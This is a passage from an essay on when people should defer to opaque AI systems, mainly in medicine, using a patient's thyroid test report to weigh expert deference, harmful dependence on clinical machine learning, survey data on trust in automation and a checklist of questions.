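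Ross doesn't think this justifies every opaque system. The proposal adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert. An opaque model is a candidate for important work only if neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale, no transparent model could do it in practice, and nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. Joan's program might well fail this test. Doctors can often recognise an overactive thyroid from a couple of hormone levels, so a short published rule might work as well as a neural network, in which case the clinic should use the rule.

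Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that reliability isn't enough for knowledge, which also needs a basis that people can reflect on. On this view, language models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but have no justification of their own. Hila worries that people will stop trying to understand things if they can get correct answers without understanding, and that society as a whole will then have fewer justified beliefs.

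Hila's description of language models is now out of date, since nobody had justified the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude found a proof. The worry about understanding is more serious, and it greatly troubled mathematicians who had a proof that none of them could explain. But it isn't a strong reason for Joan to reject a reliable report. Hila accepts that people who can't assess a claim directly can assess its source's reliability instead, as Joan does when she asks about the program's record.

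Ross's comparison is weaker in one respect because, as Duede argued, other experts can examine a doctor's reasons but not a neural network's. That gives experts a good reason to want explanations, but it doesn't give Joan a reason to want one for herself, because she couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites the philosopher Alex London's comparison with medicine, where doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work because good trials show that they do. Joan would learn more from the results of a similar trial of the program than from an account of its reasoning.

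### When dependence becomes harmful

People sometimes defer because they have no real choice. In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) discuss medical staff who use machine learning in life-critical care. They call dependence harmful when a clinician can't assess on the spot whether an output is sound and is therefore morally obliged to comply with it. Refusing would mean taking a risk with the patient that she couldn't justify at the time.

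Suppose a system warns an intensive care doctor that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She suspects a false alarm but can't say why the system raised it. If she ignores the warning and the patient dies, she will have no defence except a hunch, so she starts the treatment. By the stakes rule she may well be right, because missing a case of sepsis is far worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics. The harm is that her judgment no longer affects the decision, although the hospital still holds her responsible. Pozzi and colleagues think hospitals can reduce the problem by designing the working environment better. They could, for instance, display the measurements behind each warning or give her a colleague to consult.

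Anyone who relies on such a doctor gains no assurance from her agreement if she would have complied even when she disagreed. Joan should therefore ask the doctor who signed her report what he would have done if he had disagreed with it. If he has never rejected a report, or would have to defend himself to management for doing so, his signature should give her little assurance.

### How people actually defer

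The way people respond to displayed reasoning suggests that many defer for poor reasons. Many chatbots now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and show users the steps or a summary of them. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, these steps make a system appear to think. People defer when they also believe that the system is superior to them. Appearing to think isn't enough, because people know plenty of others who can think but whom they wouldn't ask to calculate a drug dose.

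The paper cites several studies but reports no experiment of its own. In one study, some clinicians who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, laypeople were more likely than experienced doctors to follow wrong advice when an explanation came with it. In general, explanations seem to make clinicians give more weight to a machine's advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. The paper also cites a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked on a link to check it.

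The written steps may not match how the system reached its answer, and even if they do, the reasoning may be wrong. The paper therefore recommends that developers actively discourage people from asking models for their reasons. This goes too far, because people can check some of the claims in an explanation. If a chatbot's explanation says that Joan's hormone level has doubled since last year, she can look at last year's result. She should treat the explanation as a list of things to check, and not trust it more because it sounds intelligent.

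In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) surveyed 610 people in Italy to examine a broader influence, general trust in automation. They asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "Automated systems generally work well", and then gave them imaginary situations. In one, they were driving to a friend's house and had to choose between the friend's directions and a navigation system's. In another, they were falsely accused of a crime and could choose a judge, a jury, an AI or some combination to try them.

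People who trusted automation more were also slightly more willing to defer to AI. The strongest correlation, with willingness to let AI replace experts, was 0.26, which means that trust in automation accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in that willingness. The correlation for following the navigation system was 0.16. Milella and Cabitza say that most of the differences between high-trust and low-trust people are too small to matter in practice. The sample was narrow, because the survey started with computer science students, who passed it on to others, and over 60 per cent of respondents were under 26. They answered between November 2022 and January 2024, when most people had much less experience of AI. The answers show what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do.

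It is mildly reassuring that general trust in machines explains so little, because such trust is a bad reason to defer. Joan's liking for technology, a vague belief that computers are cleverer than people, and the fluency of an explanation would all be the same whether her report was right or wrong. A good reason to defer is something that would probably have been different if the report were wrong, such as the result of an independent test, the signature of a reviewer who often rejects reports, or a second blood sample. We can't learn from the survey how well people use such reasons, because most of its questions didn't provide any.

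### The order of the questions

Joan can save herself work by asking first the questions whose answers may make the others unnecessary.

1. *What happens if I act on this and it is wrong, and what do I gain if it is right?* If the decision is trivial or easy to reverse, she can act on the result and stop here. Otherwise the ratio tells her how strong the evidence has to be.
2. *Can anyone check this result directly?* If a repeat test costs little, it is better than any amount of research into the program.
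3. *What do I know that the machine didn't?* She should mention the biotin, her symptoms and anything else about her case before she asks how reliable the program is, because its record may not apply to her.
4. *How often is it right in cases like mine, and who counted?* She needs a figure for this task and this version of the program, preferably from someone the maker doesn't employ.
5. *What exactly is the person who signed it vouching for?* It could be the result, the method, what the output means, or only a promise to answer for mistakes. She should also ask what he checked and whether he could have refused to sign.
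6. *Are the odds better than the ratio from the first question?* If they are, she should defer, even if the answer surprises her and she can't follow the reasoning. If they aren't, or if nobody can give her even a rough idea of them, she should wait, get another test, or choose a step that she can reverse.
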